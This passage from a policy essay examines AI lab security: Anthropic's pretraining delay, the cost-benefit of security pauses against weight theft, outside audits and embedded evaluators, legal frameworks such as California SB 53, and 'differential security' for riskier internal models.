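The restricted computers are the strongest evidence of lasting change, because researchers will have to work with them long after the delay ends. By October, Anthropic had also begun to put the controls from its small extreme-security prototype into production, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The 18,000 fixes are harder to judge, because Anthropic hasn't said how serious the issues were or how many others it had found but not yet fixed.

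*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the delay. He says the main purpose was to gain time to improve the security of the next model's weights and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. This is evidence against the pessimists' premise that no lab will slow down for security while its rivals keep going.

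The newsletter post *Same Song, New Ticker* is more sceptical. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training begin, and the company alone decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing new models to customers during the same months. The post still accepts that something changed, because Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in a share prospectus filed on 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk.

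Anthropic also adopted a rule that it will wait two weeks before using a new leading model to make future models more capable. Security and safety work are exempt, so the company's defenders could have the model largely to themselves during that time. Two weeks is long enough to search a large program for flaws or to install the most urgent fixes. But Anthropic itself decides which research counts as making models safer and which counts as making them more capable, and many experiments do both.

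### Does acting alone cost too much?

Anthropic bases its 2026 policy on the claim that one lab pausing alone to build protections could make the world less safe. If the others continue, the labs with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful lab loses its influence. Amodei adds that leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week pause could therefore use up much of a lab's lead over its American competitors.

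This argument is weaker for security than for other kinds of caution. Anyone who steals a careful lab's weights gets its best model without its safeguards, so poor security can also let the least careful group set the pace.

As a rough calculation, suppose a lab is nine months ahead of its Chinese rivals and a theft would erase the whole lead. A delay of a month and a half to improve security is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft by about 17 percentage points (1.5/9). If the new protections also cover the next two models, a reduction of about 6 points for each of the three models is enough. If a theft would erase only half the lead, because the thief lacks chips, the required reductions double. These reductions seem achievable for a lab that starts with weak security, but much less so for one whose security is already strong.

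The calculation changes if the lab mainly cares about a competitor in California. A six-week delay could use up half of a three-month lead over that competitor, while a Chinese theft might not change the American labs' ranking. The delay would then help the country but hurt the lab's market share. So fear of theft alone is unlikely to make a lab spend as much on security as a government would want, even if its managers estimate the risk correctly.

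Amodei thinks competition can also encourage responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best for the leading company. The essay *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* replies that trying to lead also encourages everyone to build more capable AI sooner, which isn't worth it if even the best available safety practices are inadequate.

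Recruits and customers can reward a lab only for what they can see, such as a published safety policy. They can't see whether it has forgotten a copy of its model weights on an old server. The race Amodei describes would probably improve security much more if labs published results that outsiders could compare.

### Outside checks

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its security measures and how well they work. Its policy requires an outside review only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information. The company's board of trustees can ask for a review in other cases. Reviewers and their organisations must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they are allowed to publish criticism.

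Anthropic also commissions a roughly annual review of whether it followed its own procedures. In an account of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admits to small violations, such as finishing a set of evaluations three days late. Such a review can catch a missed deadline, but it wouldn't show whether an intruder could reach the weights. A more useful report would give the results of simulated attacks and withhold the details until the lab has fixed the flaws.

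Embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with access like an employee's, could answer some of the doubts about Anthropic's delay by checking when training started and whether the restricted computers were in use by then. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and AI companies advocated similar steps in the voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September. Evaluators also increase the number of insiders, so a lab should give them plenty of access to records and meetings but none to the weights, which they don't need for this work.

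### Legal duties

Existing laws make it harder for a lab to ignore its own policy. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes a section on security, to explain how the company meets that law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

A legal duty to keep its own security promises can tempt a lab to promise less, because committing to stop leading states carries much more legal risk than committing to "appropriate" controls. The EU code partly addresses this problem, because signatories agree to adopt a framework that goes beyond current best practice (METR, 2025). But if the whole industry is at SL3, best practice is still too weak to stop a leading intelligence agency.

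Amodei proposes a stricter law that would require developers to assess their security before training a new leading model or using it internally, and would let a regulator block either step if the risk was unacceptable. *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that he also wants every leading lab to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. If they all waited, American labs would lose much less ground to one another than if one waited alone. They would still lose part of their lead over China, so the wait would have to improve security enough to justify that loss.

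Regulators would need people who can judge a lab's defences, and there seem to be few to hire, since Chaver counted about 120 experts. A bad rule could also lock labs into today's methods, so testing whether attackers can reach a dummy file would be better than requiring a long list of products.

### Stricter security for the most dangerous models

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes "differential security", under which a lab gives its strongest protection to internal models that are riskier than anything it has released. It recommends protection roughly equal to SL4 or better for those models. To find them, a lab would keep a full inventory of its internal models and use an automated check to flag the ones that need closer examination. This is meant to catch variants that a small safety team makes for its own use and that nobody evaluates.

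If a lab applies its strictest security rules only to staff who use its riskiest model, fewer people have to work under them. If the rules slow research by 20 percent and cover a tenth of researchers, the lab as a whole slows by about 2 percent. But if the riskiest model is also the best research assistant, most of the lab may want to use it. With 80 percent of researchers under the rules, the lab slows by 16 percent, and managers will be tempted to make exceptions.

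OpenAI's 2025 framework accepts the principle for models with Critical abilities, and Anthropic's restricted computers apply a version of it. The essay also recommends asking staff how stricter rules would affect their work before imposing them. This could prevent some of the workarounds researchers invent when a rule makes an ordinary task impossible.

The essay recommends that the US government contribute expertise and money. The richest labs may need the money less than the expertise. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, for example, held a stake in OpenAI worth about $220 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation, and the essay suggests that some of this kind of wealth could pay for security tools that everyone can use. But labs can't buy access to classified warnings about foreign spies or to the government's files on job candidates, so without the government's help a lab could hire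 a spy even if it followed all its own rules.
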